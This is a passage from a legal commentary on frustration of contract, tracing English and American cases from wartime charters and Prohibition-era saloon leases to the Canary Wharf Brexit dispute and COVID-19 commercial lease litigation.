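A year later, in *Bank Line v Capel*, Lord Sumner stated the general point that parties may provide for an event without meaning that provision to be the only one that applies to it. The government had requisitioned a ship before a one-year charter could begin. The charter mentioned government interference and gave the hirer an option to cancel if unforeseen circumstances prevented delivery. The House of Lords still held that frustration had ended the charter.

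*Force Majeure, Frustration and Supervening Illegality*, from the London barristers' chambers 3VB, discusses an employment contract with a term about sickness or incapacity. A court held that the term did not apply to an employee permanently disabled by a heart attack. The paper points out that in many such cases the court first decides that frustration would otherwise end the contract and only then asks whether the clause prevents it, and that this order influences the result. A judge who begins with the clause may read it more generously, so it is unsafe to assume that courts always read these clauses narrowly.

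### Risks that come with the property

Even without a relevant clause, one party may bear the risk because of what it knew or the nature of the deal. In *Walton Harvey v Walker and Homfrays* (1931), the owners of a Manchester hotel had given an advertising company the right to keep an electric sign on the roof for seven years. During that time the city council bought the hotel under its compulsory powers and demolished it. The owners could no longer provide the roof, much as in the case of the burnt music hall, but the Court of Appeal made them pay damages.

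When they signed, the owners knew that the council might take the building, but the advertising company did not. Foreseeability is best used in cases like this. Only the owners could have raised the subject, so it was fair to treat their unqualified promise of seven years as accepting the risk. In the car dealer's case both sides could see the danger, so the same inference is less secure.

The decision in *Amalgamated Investment v John Walker* (1976) was harsher on the claimant. A property company agreed in September 1973 to buy a warehouse for £1.71 million, intending to redevelop it. Before the contract, it had asked the seller whether the building was on the government's list of protected historic buildings, and the seller truthfully said no. The government listed the building within two days of the contract. Without the prospect of redevelopment, the warehouse was worth about £200,000,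 roughly 88 per cent less than the price.

The Court of Appeal held the buyer to the contract. Every owner of an old building runs the risk that the government will list it, and the buyer's question showed that it knew this. The buyer may have asked in order to avoid the risk rather than accept it, but the seller had promised only that the building was unlisted when the seller answered, and the buyer could have made the purchase conditional on the building staying unlisted.

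The American hop growers escaped a slightly greater loss than the English buyer's, although at least one bidder had foreseen it. The difference between the two decisions is hard to explain by foresight alone. The English buyer at least received a warehouse it could use or let, whereas the growers would have received a permission that nobody needed.

### Events that a party brings on itself

A party cannot rely on an event it caused. Deliberate sabotage and Sovfracht's breach of the clause about dangerous zones are easy cases. Cases are more difficult when an outside event leaves a party unable to perform all its contracts and the party chooses which to give up.

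Lord Wright's opinion in *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935) concerned a Canadian company that operated five fishing trawlers, including the *St. Cuthbert*, which it hired from Ocean Trawlers. In July 1932 the two companies renewed the hire for a year at $590.97 a month, a quarter less than before. Both knew by then that fishing with the ship's type of net required a government licence, and that the minister could limit the number of licences.

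The company applied for five licences in March 1933. The ministry offered three and asked which trawlers should have them. The company named three trawlers other than the *St. Cuthbert*, which it returned on 1 May, and refused to pay any more hire. Ocean Trawlers claimed six months' payments, about $3,546 in total.

The company won at trial but lost on appeal. The appeal judges thought that by renewing at a lower rate, without a protective clause, it had taken the risk of being refused a licence. They also thought that the *St. Cuthbert* had no licence because of the company's own choice. Wright, in the Privy Council, upheld the result on the second ground. The company could have had a licence for the ship, and its reasons for preferring the others were irrelevant. He did not decide the first ground, though he expressed no disagreement with it.

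Wright compared the case with *Krell v. Henry* because Ocean Trawlers, like Krell, was ready to hand over what it had promised. He noted that other judges had questioned *Krell*, and he called it "certainly not one to be extended". He said it was particularly difficult to apply when both parties had known of the risk and the hirer had made an unconditional promise.

The ruling seems harsh, because two of the five trawlers had to go without a licence whatever the company chose. If it had hired all five from different owners, it would have had to pay both owners whose ships it left out, since it could have chosen either ship. But the ruling puts the loss on the party that makes the choice. If its choice released it, the company could decide which owners would bear the loss, and would naturally leave out the ships with the highest hire.

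In *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmuller B.V.* (1990), usually called *The Super Servant Two*, the English Court of Appeal applied the same rule to a carrier with less freedom. Lord Justice Bingham gave the main judgment. Wijsmuller had agreed in July 1980 to carry a drilling rig from Japan to the North Sea the following summer. The contract let it use either of two special barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It planned to use *Super Servant Two*, which sank in January 1981 while unloading another rig. *Super Servant One* was already booked for that summer under two other contracts. Wijsmuller used it to carry one of the lost barge's other cargoes, but not this rig.

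The judges had to decide the legal position both if Wijsmuller's negligence had sunk the barge and if it had not. According to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Lauritzen A/A v. Wijsmuller BV*, the claim of frustration failed either way. Wijsmuller could still have used the surviving barge, so it failed to perform because it chose to keep that barge for other customers. Negligence alone would also have defeated the claim, even though Wijsmuller owed the rig's owners no contractual duty to look after the barge before the voyage.

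*Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses*, a journal note on the trial judge's decision, had already criticised this result. A supplier who loses part of its stock through no fault of its own, and cannot serve all its customers, will be in breach of its contracts with those it cannot supply. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code instead requires a seller of goods in that position to divide what is left fairly among its customers. This works for goods that can be divided, such as grain, but the owners of the rig could not have used half a voyage.

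Wijsmuller's contract had a force majeure clause that allowed it to cancel for accidents at sea. The trial judge held that Wijsmuller could use the clause if the barge had sunk without negligence, and nobody appealed against that ruling. The clause could therefore excuse Wijsmuller after a blameless accident, even though frustration could not. *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration*, a note on the appeal, points out this practical advantage of a well-drafted clause.

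Bingham held that the clause did not protect Wijsmuller if it had been negligent. Nearly all the other events in the list, such as wars, strikes and the closure of canals, were outside its control. A neighbouring clause about damage to the rig applied "howsoever caused", but the cancellation clause had no such words. He also noted that the owners could readily insure the rig against damage, but would have found it much harder to insure against a carrier that carelessly lost its barge and then cancelled.

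## Commercial leases before COVID-19: saloons, wartime limits and Brexit

Wijsmuller's contract had a clause that could release the company after an accident that wasn't its fault. A tenant without such a clause has to rely on frustration if the premises become useless. For much of the twentieth century, English judges doubted that frustration could end a lease.

### Why leases seemed immune

A lease is a contract, but it also gives the tenant an estate in land, a property right that lasts for a fixed term. The landlord's main promise is to give the tenant exclusive possession. As Sawtell explains in Oxford Law Blogs' *The doctrine of frustration, land law, and responses to Covid-19* (2020), the landlord has kept that promise once the tenant moves in, so little of the landlord's performance remains for a later event to frustrate. On this view, a tenant who takes a ten-year lease of a shop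 is like a buyer, who cannot return the shop if trade collapses. The tenant bears the same risk for ten years, and how he uses the shop is his own concern.

This argument is more recent than the rule that tenants must pay. *Paradine v. Jane* (1647) concerned a lease, but Lord Hailsham pointed out in the House of Lords in *National Carriers Ltd v Panalpina (Northern) Ltd* (1980) that the judges had relied only on the tenant's absolute promise, not on his estate in the land. In *Taylor v. Caldwell*, the parties had called their deal a letting and the payment rent. Blackburn decided that it was a licence, a permission to use the premises that creates no estate, but added that the distinction made no difference to the case.

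The comparison between a tenant and a buyer is also imperfect. An owner whose shop fails can usually try another business there or sell the building. A tenant pays for possession throughout the lease, which may allow only one use and prevent him from passing the premises to anyone else.

### An Austrian's flat and a building site

In *London and Northern Estates Company v. Schlesinger* (1916), an Austrian had taken a three-year lease of a flat at Westcliff-on-Sea, on the Essex coast, before the First World War. The war made him an enemy alien, and a government order barred enemy aliens from living in the area without an exemption. His landlords sued for unpaid rent, and he argued that the order had ended the lease.

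Mr Justice Avory and Mr Justice Lush held that he had to pay. The order stopped him from living in the flat but not from holding the lease. He could still assign it or sublet the flat with the landlords' consent, which they could not unreasonably withhold, and Avory added that the tenant could have lent the flat to friends. Lush also reasoned that the lease had created an estate in land, which the order had not taken away.

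Mr Justice Marcus Smith reviewed the decision a century later in the High Court's *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019). He doubted that Lush's second reason was still good law but accepted the first. In his view, a legal ban frustrates a lease only if it removes all or substantially all of the tenant's benefit.

The first reason is better because it concerns what the tenant could still do. But a right to sublet is worth only what someone will pay for the premises. The trial judge thought Schlesinger might even let the flat at a profit, and in the passages Smith quotes, neither appeal judge asked how much rent a flat on that coast would bring in wartime.

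In *Cricklewood Property and Investment Trust v. Leighton's Investment Trust* (1945), the House of Lords considered whether frustration could end a lease. The tenants had a 99-year building lease from 1936 and were to put up shops, but wartime restrictions stopped the work. All five judges held that the rent was still due, since the restrictions would probably take up only a few of the more than ninety years left. They disagreed on the principle. Two thought that frustration might end a lease in a rare case, two thought that it never could, and the fifth left the question open. The Court of Appeal's earlier decision against frustration in the same case therefore continued to bind lower courts.

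### The warehouse in Hull

The House of Lords returned to the question in *National Carriers*, decided in December 1980 but usually cited as a 1981 case. Panalpina had leased a warehouse in Kingston Street, Hull, for ten years from 1 January 1974. Vehicles could reach its loading bay only from that street. A derelict Victorian warehouse stood opposite. The government had listed it as a historic building, so demolishing it required a minister's consent, and objections from local conservationists made a public inquiry necessary. Because the derelict building was dangerous, the city council closed the street to vehicles on 16 May 1979.

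When the appeal was heard, the judges expected the street to reopen around the new year, about 20 months after it closed. Until then the warehouse was useless for the only purpose the lease allowed. Panalpina could not sublet it or use it for anything else without the landlord's written consent. The rent had risen to £13,300 a year, and the landlord sued for £5,115.38 in instalments due on 1 April and 1 July 1979. The lease suspended the rent after a fire but had no similar provision for a blocked street.

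Panalpina lost because the lease had a ten-year term and the interruption was temporary, according to a case note, *National Carriers Ltd v Panalpina (Northern) Ltd*. But the judges held by four to one that frustration can in principle end a lease. Robertson's *Frustrated Leases*, a Canadian law review article, notes that English and Canadian courts had generally said it never could, and its subtitle sums up the change as no to "never" but "rarely if ever".

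How much a closure matters depends on the period a court compares it with. Panalpina's lease was for 120 months, and about 55½ remained when the street closed.

| Comparison | Calculation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Closure against the whole term | 20 ÷ 120 | 17 per cent |
| Closure against the time left when the street closed | 20 ÷ 55½ | 36 per cent |

The second figure is the better guide because frustration ends only future duties. Lord Simon's test in the same case also depends on how far the event has changed the nature of the "outstanding" rights and obligations. A landlord will prefer the first figure, since he can argue that the parties made one bargain for ten years and that the tenant has already enjoyed more than five good years. Panalpina failed even on the second figure, because it could expect nearly three more years of normal use after the street reopened.

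Nearly everything else in the case favoured the tenant, who was allowed only one use of the property, could not sublet freely and was not responsible for the ruin. If the street had closed in May 1982, the same 20-month closure would have lasted for the rest of the lease, and Panalpina would have had a much better claim.

### Saloon leases under Prohibition

American courts had already faced leases whose permitted use disappeared altogether. Around the First World War, local bans and then national Prohibition made it illegal to sell alcohol, and thousands of saloon keepers and liquor dealers lost their trade. Many had signed leases that described the business they were to run.

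In *Industrial Development & Land Co. v. Goldschmidt* (1922), a California appeals court held that national Prohibition had ended a lease. The two defendants had leased property in Los Angeles for a winery or liquor business, for five years from 1 July 1915, at $250 a month. They left when Prohibition took effect in January 1920 and offered $133.07 for the first part of that month, but the landlord wanted rent for the whole term.

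The California judges acknowledged that other courts had decided such cases for the landlord. Some of those courts reasoned that a tenant was released only if the landlord evicted him, and that a tenant who feared a change in the law should have asked for a clause covering it. The California judges thought it sounder to start from ordinary contract law. A contract to do something illegal is void, so in their view a contract to do something that later becomes illegal stops having effect.

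This reasoning applies only if the tenant must carry on the prohibited business. The court therefore distinguished restrictive clauses, which allow only one use, from permissive clauses, which merely mention a use the tenant may make. A clause saying that the tenant "may" run a saloon is permissive. The Los Angeles tenants had agreed to use the premises only for a liquor business unless the landlord consented to another use.

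The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply. The same court had earlier classified a clause as permissive when it said the premises were to be "used for the purpose of" running a retail liquor establishment. The 1922 judges explained that their colleagues had read that lease as a whole and interpreted it generously to the landlord. That explanation would not help a landlord or tenant trying to classify a clause from its wording alone.

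The Los Angeles lease also let the tenants sublet. The landlord had promised to consent if the proposed business was legitimate and the subtenant was responsible and of good character. The judges said this did not change the restriction on the tenants' own use. They did not ask whether the tenants could find a grocer to take the premises, as an English judge who followed *Schlesinger* probably would have. With only five and a half months left, the tenants might have struggled to find one.

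Those months were 9 per cent of the whole term but all of what remained. If judges always compared an interruption with the whole term, the tenants would have had one of the weakest claims in these cases, even though Prohibition had ended their business for the rest of the lease.

The Supreme Court of California refused to hear a further appeal, but added that a tenant who kept possession after his business became illegal could not use the illegality as a reason for paying no rent. The tenants in this case had moved out and given the premises back.

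That qualification counted against the defendant in *Grace v. Croninger* (1936), decided by the California Court of Appeal. The lease, at $650 a month, allowed the premises to be used only as "a saloon and cigar store", although the tenant could sublet for a cigar store or a shoe-shining business. A wartime ban on selling alcohol for drinking took effect on 1 July 1919, four months before the lease ended. The tenant stayed and served soft drinks but paid no rent. The landlord sued the guarantor of the rent and won.

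The judges' reasons were that the tenant had stayed in possession and could still legally sell cigars, shine shoes and run part of the saloon business, because a saloon also sells soft drinks. They found that American courts agreed almost unanimously that a ban on liquor does not release a tenant whose lease is not solely for the liquor trade.

The argument about soft drinks is the weakest part of the California decision, because tenants paid saloon rents to sell liquor. In *Kahn v. Wilhelm* (1915), the Arkansas Supreme Court defined "saloon" more realistically, as a place for selling intoxicating liquor. That court also treated a lease for "a hotel and saloon" as having a single purpose, although a hotel without a bar can still rent out bedrooms. Even so, the California result was sound, because the tenant occupied the premises for all four months and kept trading there.

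### Neon signs and hazardous chemicals

*20th Century Lites, Inc. v. Goodman* (1944), which arose during the Second World War, is a closer case on partial use. It concerned a hire of equipment, so no estate in land complicated the question. Goodman ran a drive-in restaurant in California. On 3 September 1941 he agreed to hire neon signs for 36 months, and on 5 August 1942 the government banned outdoor lighting between sunset and sunrise.

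The sign company argued that customers could still read the lettering by day, and that Goodman could light the signs in daylight. The court considered these uses too minor to matter. The contract described the equipment as an "electrical advertising display". Goodman had told the company's agent that his restaurant was partly hidden on a side street and that he needed to attract people at night. The agent had demonstrated an especially bright tube for the tower and said it would be visible from far away. The company had therefore sold the signs for the use that the order prohibited. The judges did not ask whether Goodman should have foreseen a blackout. Foreseeability counted against the car dealer in *Lloyd v. Murphy*.

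The government lifted the ban on 1 November 1943, after about 15 months. If the 36-month term ran from the date of the contract, about 25 months remained when the ban began, and the ban took up about 60 per cent of them. On a rehearing, the court considered whether the ban had only suspended the contract. It held that frustration ends a contract at once, so Goodman did not have to resume payments when the ban ended. The judges relied on a First World War case in which ships were banned from leaving port because of the danger from submarines. In that case, nobody could say how long the danger would last, and business people had to make decisions without knowing.

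This rule is sensible because neither Goodman nor the sign company could have planned around a contract that might revive at any moment. It also helps explain the different result in Hull. The closure there depended on an inquiry and a demolition, and people could roughly estimate how long those would take, whereas the blackout depended on the course of the war.

A half-century later, the Supreme Court of Iowa applied section 265 of the Restatement to a lease in *Mel Frank Tool & Supply, Inc. vs. Di-Chem Company* (1998). Di-Chem, a chemical distributor, had taken a three-year lease from June 1994 on a building in Council Bluffs for "storage and distribution". In July 1995 city officials inspected the building under a new fire code and gave Di-Chem seven days to remove its hazardous materials. The building needed sprinklers, an exhaust system and controls for spills and drainage. The landlord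 thought this work too expensive, and Di-Chem left at the end of October with 19 months left on the lease.

The court held Di-Chem liable for $55,913.77 in rent. It stated that a tenant must keep paying if the lease still allows some "serviceable use", even an unprofitable one. Di-Chem had never shown how much of its stock was hazardous. In a letter, it had complained only that it could not store "all" of its inventory, and one of its witnesses said it also dealt in food additives.

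The judges relied on *Conklin v. Silver* (1919), another Iowa case, in which a lease allowed only an "iron, metal, and rag business". A new law then banned storing rags in buildings that were not fireproof. The tenants still owed rent because they could go on dealing in scrap metal.

The Iowa court probably did not mean its test to defeat a tenant who could still store a single pallet of food additives, though read literally it would. The court criticised Di-Chem for not proving what percentage of its stock was hazardous or how much profit it would lose, and neither figure would matter if any remaining use defeated the claim. A tenant in Di-Chem's position should therefore bring its stock records to court. If 95 per cent of Di-Chem's goods had been hazardous, it could have argued that the rest were as minor as Goodman's unlit signs.

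### The European Medicines Agency at Canary Wharf

The longest lease in dispute after *National Carriers* belonged to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU body that coordinates the evaluation of medicines. At the time of the dispute, its host country, the UK, was leaving the EU. On 5 August 2011 the EMA had committed to leasing part of an office block at Canary Wharf, a business district in east London, for its new headquarters. The landlord had laid only the foundations and would not have built the rest without a major tenant. The 25-year lease ran from 1 July 2014 to 30 June 2039.

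The agency had asked for a break clause, which would have let it end the lease early. The landlord resisted the clause but gave the agency rent concessions. The agency could assign the lease or sublet the whole of its space, on conditions that protected the landlord's income.

In August 2017, a year after the referendum on EU membership, the agency wrote that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease. The EU then ordered the agency to move to Amsterdam. The landlord asked the High Court to declare that the lease would continue, and Smith gave judgment on 20 February 2019, five weeks before Britain was due to leave. He first considered a departure without a withdrawal agreement, because that would affect the agency most severely.

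More than 20 years of the term remained, about four-fifths of the total. The agency was going to lose the use of its offices for all of that time, so its argument about time was much stronger than Panalpina's. It made two separate claims.

#### The claim that the law would prevent any use

The agency's main argument was illegality. It said that an EU body would have no legal power to occupy, assign or sublet premises outside the EU, or even to pay rent for them. The agency took this extreme position because, if it could still sublet, the Austrian tenant's case, *Schlesinger*, would be a precedent against it.

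Smith rejected the argument for three reasons:

- EU law did not remove the agency's power to deal with property in a country outside the Union, and it did not require the agency to leave London.
- Even if EU law had removed that power, English law governed the lease and would not treat the tenant's incapacity under its own foreign law as frustration.
- Any frustration would be self-induced, because the EU could have made arrangements for the agency's London lease when it ordered the move.

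He accepted that if the agency had been right about its powers, and if English law took account of them, the agency would have lost every way of using the offices. The lease would then have ended, unless the agency had itself induced the frustration.

The third reason is the most doubtful, because the EU made the regulation and the agency had to obey it, whereas the trawler company in the fishing case chose which ships to license. Smith answered that the agency could not rely on the EU's order to leave London while ignoring how the EU might have worded it. His answer works only if a court treats the agency and the EU as one party, although the agency has its own legal personality. But the first two reasons were enough to defeat the claim.

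#### The claim that both sides wanted a headquarters

The agency argued in the alternative that both parties had intended the building to be its headquarters for 25 years, and that Brexit had destroyed this common purpose. Smith used the multi-factor approach from *The Sea Angel*.

Smith first considered whether Brexit could have been foreseen in August 2011, when the agency became bound to take the lease. Two professors of politics had collected what people were saying about EU membership at that time. British withdrawal was then a theoretical possibility, but most of the public debate concerned the terms of membership. A lawyer from DLA Piper, the agency's solicitors, testified that the firm first considered Brexit in property deals in 2016. Smith concluded that he could infer nothing from the absence of a Brexit clause.

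That finding favoured the agency but did not help it much, because Smith described the relevant event more broadly, as the agency having to leave its offices for reasons beyond its control. Such an event was foreseeable over 25 years, and the lease provided for it. The agency could assign or sublet, and if it could not meet the conditions for doing so, it would keep the premises and pay the rent. Those provisions applied whatever the reason for leaving.

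The agency could fairly object that a judge can describe an event so broadly that almost any lease has provided for it. A right to sublet is common and does not show that the parties thought about the end of EU membership. Smith's broader description was still reasonable here, because the clauses dealt in great detail with the tenant leaving the premises entirely, and the landlord had negotiated them to protect its income.

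The special features of the offices did not establish a common purpose either. The agency had a conference centre with seating like that of the United Nations and an unusually large restaurant, to serve about 30,000 visiting delegates a year. It also had a say in the building's design. Smith found that the landlord had agreed to this only because the agency's wishes fitted what would attract other tenants. The landlord wanted a long and secure income, while the agency wanted suitable offices, a low rent and freedom to leave. Unlike the strict saloon leases, the agency's lease prohibited only certain uses, and it did not require the agency to use the building as its headquarters.

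Smith proposed asking whether a lower price would have removed the complaint. If so, the claimant has merely made a bad bargain. Hutton could have run his boat trip at a profit if the hire had been cheap enough, but a lower price would not have helped Henry, who had no procession to watch. Smith likened the agency to Hutton because it had paid too much for a lease that was too inflexible.

The test is useful, but it depends on the right to sublet. A lower rent would have helped the agency only because it could then have sublet the offices at a rent that covered its own. The agency still could not have run its headquarters from London after the EU had ordered it to leave. If the lease had prohibited subletting, the agency would have been paying for empty offices even at a large discount.

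The agency argued that it would be unfair to make it pay for two headquarters. Its London rent and service charges were about €17.7 million in 2017, roughly 14 per cent of its staff budget, and it expected the Amsterdam building to cost about €13.6 million in 2020. Smith accepted that this was an unexpected hardship. But EU institutions had examined and approved the London commitment in 2011, and the new expense came from the move to Amsterdam. The agency could have chosen a shorter lease or other premises, or paid far more for a break clause. If he released the agency, the landlord would lose the income it had relied on to finance the building.

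This is a strong answer because the agency had kept the rent concessions it received for committing to a long lease. An early break clause would probably have cost it those concessions, so it could not fairly ask a court to give it much the same right for free.

The agency obtained permission to appeal on all grounds in March 2019 and lodged its appeal on 15 April, according to the law firm Wallace's *Brexit* (2019), which expected a hearing by March 2020. The parties settled in the summer of 2019, so the Court of Appeal never ruled on the case. The agency's power to sublet had been the main obstacle to its claim, and it used that power to reduce its loss by subletting the offices to WeWork, a shared-workspace company.

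### Permitted use, subletting and the share of the term

An English tenant needs more than one or two of these factors in its favor. Panalpina had only one permitted use and could not freely sublet, but it lost because too much of its term would remain after the street reopened. The EMA stood to lose the use of its offices for the rest of its term, but it could sublet. In the car dealer's case, the Supreme Court of California thought its requirement of near-total loss applied even more clearly to leases than to ordinary contracts.

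Suppose a trader takes a five-year lease of a shop at £2,000 a month, and the government later bans the retail sale of fireworks for 18 months. If the lease allows any kind of shop, he still has to pay the rent, because he can sell something else. If it allows only fireworks, the subletting clause matters. A right to sublet to any retailer might bring in £1,500 a month, which would reduce his loss over the 18 months from £36,000 to £9,000. An English judge would almost certainly regard that as a bad bargain and hold him to the lease. A California judge who followed the decision on the Los Angeles liquor business might release him, but only if he gave up the shop.

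If he can neither change the use nor sublet, the result depends on how much of the lease remains. With 48 months left, the ban takes up 37.5 per cent of the remaining term, about the same share as in Hull, and he would probably lose. With 20 months left, it takes up 90 per cent, and he has a serious claim. None of these decisions sets a minimum percentage. A court should also consider when the ban falls, because a British firework shop makes much of its money in the weeks before 5 November. An 18-month ban covers two of those seasons if it begins in October, but only one if it begins in December.

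The trader must also decide whether he wants the lease to end. If his claim succeeds, he loses the shop, along with the chance to trade there in any months left on the lease after the ban. If he expects a good season then, he may do better to ask the landlord for a lower rent.

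## COVID-19 lease cases in the United States

In March 2020, American governors closed restaurants, shops and gyms to slow the spread of COVID-19, and many tenants faced the fireworks trader's choice between ending the lease and asking for a lower rent. Most tenants who went to court wanted to keep their premises and pay nothing for the months of closure. Frustration of purpose did not suit that request well, because it normally ends the contract.

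### What the orders stopped and what they left open

Many of the orders restricted businesses but left them some way to earn money. From noon on 24 March 2020, restaurants in Massachusetts could not serve anyone on the premises, but they could sell food for takeaway or delivery. New York closed its shops on 22 March, and by early June some were offering kerbside pickup. Gyms had fewer ways to earn money while closed. Minnesota closed them for nearly three months from mid-March and for another four weeks from 20 November. In Washington, according to the state's Court of Appeals, gyms were closed until August 2020 and again between November and January.

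Even a shop closed to customers had some use, because the tenant could keep stock and equipment there and, if the closure order let staff in, pack online orders.

Tenants who expected to reopen had good reason to keep their leases, since cafés and gyms spend heavily on fitting out their premises. On 17 March 2020, the day after Minnesota's governor ordered gyms to close, the chain Fitness International wrote to its landlord in Hopkins, proposing to stop paying rent until 30 days after the gym reopened or until 30 June, whichever came first.

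The law firm Nixon Peabody (2021) reported that retail tenants were asking to reduce or postpone rent regardless of their lease terms, and that many landlords had agreed to some temporary relief. Business tenants had less help from governments than people renting homes. Another law firm, Winthrop & Weinstine, noted in *No Refuge in Impossibility or Frustration of Purpose for Commercial Tenants* that eviction bans and public money for rent did not necessarily extend to businesses.

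### Suspension under section 269

A separate rule in section 269 of the Restatement covers temporary frustration. It suspends a party's duty while the frustration lasts. The duty resumes afterwards, unless performing it would then be "materially more burdensome" than if the frustration had never occurred, in which case the duty ends.

Suppose a tenant pays $10,000 a month in rent and an order closes the business for April, May and June. If section 269 applies, the landlord cannot treat the unpaid April rent as a default in April. But on 1 July the tenant owes the full $30,000 plus July's rent.

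Fitness International lost on this point in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Fitness International, LLC vs. City Center Ventures, LLC* (2024). It had paid the overdue rent under protest and sued for $334,922.71, including late fees. It argued that frustration had excused the rent for about three and a half months of closure, so the landlord had broken the lease by insisting on payment. The court adopted sections 265 and 269 as Minnesota's framework for such claims, as ALI recorded. It did not decide whether a tenant can sue for frustration or only use it as a defence. Either way, the closures had only delayed the rent until the gym could reopen, when all of it became due.

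The judges took the meaning of "materially more burdensome" from a Minnesota case, *Village of Minneota v. Fairbanks, Morse & Co.* (1948). In that case, wartime restrictions had delayed a construction contract until more than five years after the parties signed it, and costs had risen enormously. The court released the contractor altogether. Fitness had no comparable evidence. It had told the trial court that it was not claiming to be unable to pay, and it had paid.

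This test suits builders better than tenants. After a long delay, a builder may have to pay far more for the same materials, but a month's rent of $10,000 is the same in July as in April. The Minnesota judges also noted that Fitness had shown no financial distress and no loss that threatened its business. That suggests a poorer tenant might have won. Such a result would be odd, because contract law normally ignores whether a party can afford what it promised.

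### The café on Newbury Street

The leading win for a tenant came earlier, in the Massachusetts Superior Court's *UMNV 205–207 Newbury, LLC v. Caffé Nero Americas Inc* (2021). Caffé Nero, a chain of Italian-style coffee houses, had taken a 15-year lease from June 2017 on about 2,630 square feet in the basement of a Boston building. It spent $1.3 million and almost a year fitting out the space, and opened in June 2018.

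The lease allowed the company to use the space as a Caffé Nero café "and for no other purpose". The company had to run the café like its others in the area, where customers sat down and lingered, and could offer takeaway only from its regular sit-down menu.

After the order of 24 March, Caffé Nero closed the café and asked the landlord to waive the rent. The landlord refused on 8 April and gave the company five days to pay April's rent. On 19 May the landlord declared the lease at an end. The café reopened on 8 June with outdoor tables and could serve customers indoors again from 22 June. Caffé Nero then offered a percentage of its sales to cover the landlord's taxes, insurance and maintenance, but the landlord rejected the offer and sued. The company moved out on 29 October without having paid any rent since March.

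#### Purpose and permitted use

Judge Kenneth Salinger applied section 265 and held that Caffé Nero owed no rent from 24 March to 22 June. Neither side disputed that the purpose of the lease was to serve food and drink for customers to consume on the premises. The order had stopped this completely. Because the lease allowed no other use, both sides must have assumed that the government would not ban this one, and the landlord did not claim that either had foreseen a ban.

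Salinger said he might have decided differently if the lease had allowed other uses. He contrasted the case with *Karaa v. Kuk Yim* (2014), in which a tenant had rented a house in Belmont, Massachusetts, so that his children could go to school there. The family could not get visas to return to the United States, but the tenant had known and accepted that risk.

This reasoning is weakest on takeaway, which both the lease and the order allowed. Salinger treated indoor service as the entire purpose of the lease, so he did not ask how much Caffé Nero could have earned by selling coffee at the door. He also excused the rent for the two weeks in June when the café was serving customers outside. A takeaway counter and a few outdoor tables had some value to the tenant, though they may have been a poor substitute for a basement café.

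#### The clauses about payment

The landlord relied on two clauses. One was a force majeure clause that excused either side when a government order or another outside cause prevented it from performing. The clause excepted the payment of money and added that neither side would be excused from paying "by reason of any of the foregoing".

Salinger read "the foregoing" as referring to events that prevent a party from performing. Nothing had prevented Caffé Nero from paying rent, so in his view the clause dealt with impossibility and did not mention the loss of the lease's purpose. He found support in separate clauses about damage to the building, which reduced the rent in some circumstances and let the tenant leave if the landlord did not substantially complete repairs within 120 days. The parties had therefore dealt with one kind of frustration elsewhere in the lease.

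The other clause made rent payable "in all events" and without any reduction, suspension or defence except those set out in the lease. Since 2002, a business tenant in Massachusetts has generally been able to end the lease and stop paying rent if the landlord breaks an important promise. Landlords and tenants can agree otherwise, and Salinger thought this clause did only that. He added that it would make no business sense to limit a tenant to one narrow use and still charge rent when that use became illegal.

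His reading of the force majeure clause is reasonable, although a landlord could fairly have thought that the words "government order" and "payment of money" settled the matter. His reading of the other clause is harder to accept, because that clause ruled out suspensions and defences that the lease did not list, and the lease did not list closure by the government. A tenant with a long lease might also reasonably agree to keep paying through a short closure in return for a lower rent.

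Schwartz agrees with Salinger that a typical force majeure clause leaves frustration available, but notes that courts have split on the issue. The *Collection of New York Cases Rejecting Impossibility and Frustration of Purpose Theories*, a list on a legal blog, includes *Gap Inc. v. Ponte Gadea*, a federal decision from March 2021 in which a force majeure clause ruled out frustration. The judge held that the parties had contemplated a shutdown because the clause mentioned government controls during a public emergency.

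#### What the decision left open

The ruling meant that Caffé Nero was not in default in May, so the landlord's attempt to end the lease that month had no effect. Salinger did not decide whether the company owed rent from 22 June until it left in October, or damages for the rest of the 15-year lease.

The judge also did not explain why frustration lasted only three months. Section 265 ends all of a party's remaining duties, but he used it to cancel part of the rent while the lease continued. If he had used section 269, Caffé Nero would normally have owed that rent once indoor service resumed. Three months was only about 2 per cent of the time left on the lease, far too little to justify ending it.

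The law firm Mayer Brown's *COVID-19 and Frustration of Purpose* (2021) called the Boston decision the first pandemic case, to the firm's knowledge, in which a court excused rent because of frustration. A trial judge in Chicago had done so a month earlier, though an appeal court later reversed that decision. K&L Gates' *COVID-19 Continues to Leave Commercial Landlords and Tenants Frustrated* (March 2021) suggested that the Boston decision might give tenants leverage in negotiations, but appeal courts soon made that leverage much weaker.

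### New York: shops that could reopen

The clothing retailer Gap had a ten-year lease on a shop in Manhattan's Financial District, which it asked the courts to cancel. It also claimed a rent reduction. According to Law360's *The Gap's Bid To End NYC Lease Over Virus Faces Skepticism* (2021), Gap argued that it could not operate as a quality retailer with plexiglass and other health measures, and the judges were incredulous.

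In *Gap, Inc. v 170 Broadway Retail Owner, LLC* (2021), the New York Appellate Division ruled against Gap, holding that frustration does not apply unless a tenant has been "completely deprived of the benefit of its bargain". Gap had not sued until July 2020, when its shop could reopen. The lease reduced the rent after a "casualty", but the judges took that to mean an incident that physically damaged the building.

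The lease also allowed only the rent reductions it expressly listed, so the judges thought the closure did not reduce what Gap owed. Salinger had declined to apply a similar limit in Caffé Nero's lease, but the New York reading is closer to the wording of these clauses.

In *Valentino U.S.A., Inc. v 693 Fifth Owner LLC* (2022), the New York Appellate Division rejected the fashion house Valentino's frustration claim. Valentino argued that it could no longer offer a luxury experience in its Fifth Avenue shop. But it had been selling at the kerb since 4 June 2020 and seeing customers by appointment since 22 June, and the court held that the purpose of the lease had not been "completely thwarted".

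They also gave a reason that is too broad, describing the bargain as rent in exchange for occupying the premises and concluding that temporary limits on in-person trading did not raise the issue of frustration at all. If occupation is the only purpose of a lease, no ban on the tenant's business could ever frustrate it while the tenant can still occupy the premises. The American saloon cases and Salinger's decision define the purpose more narrowly, by the use that the lease allowed. Valentino would have lost anyway because it was back in business within months.

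In the New York case *Gap, Inc. v 44-45 Broadway Leasing Co. LLC*, the interruption was short compared with the leases. Gap's flagship shops in Times Square were closed from 22 March to 22 June 2020, and their leases ran until the summer of 2032. Gap argued that the shutdown and the later health rules had ended the leases, but it lost for the same reason as in the Financial District case.

### Chicago and Annapolis: the value of takeaway

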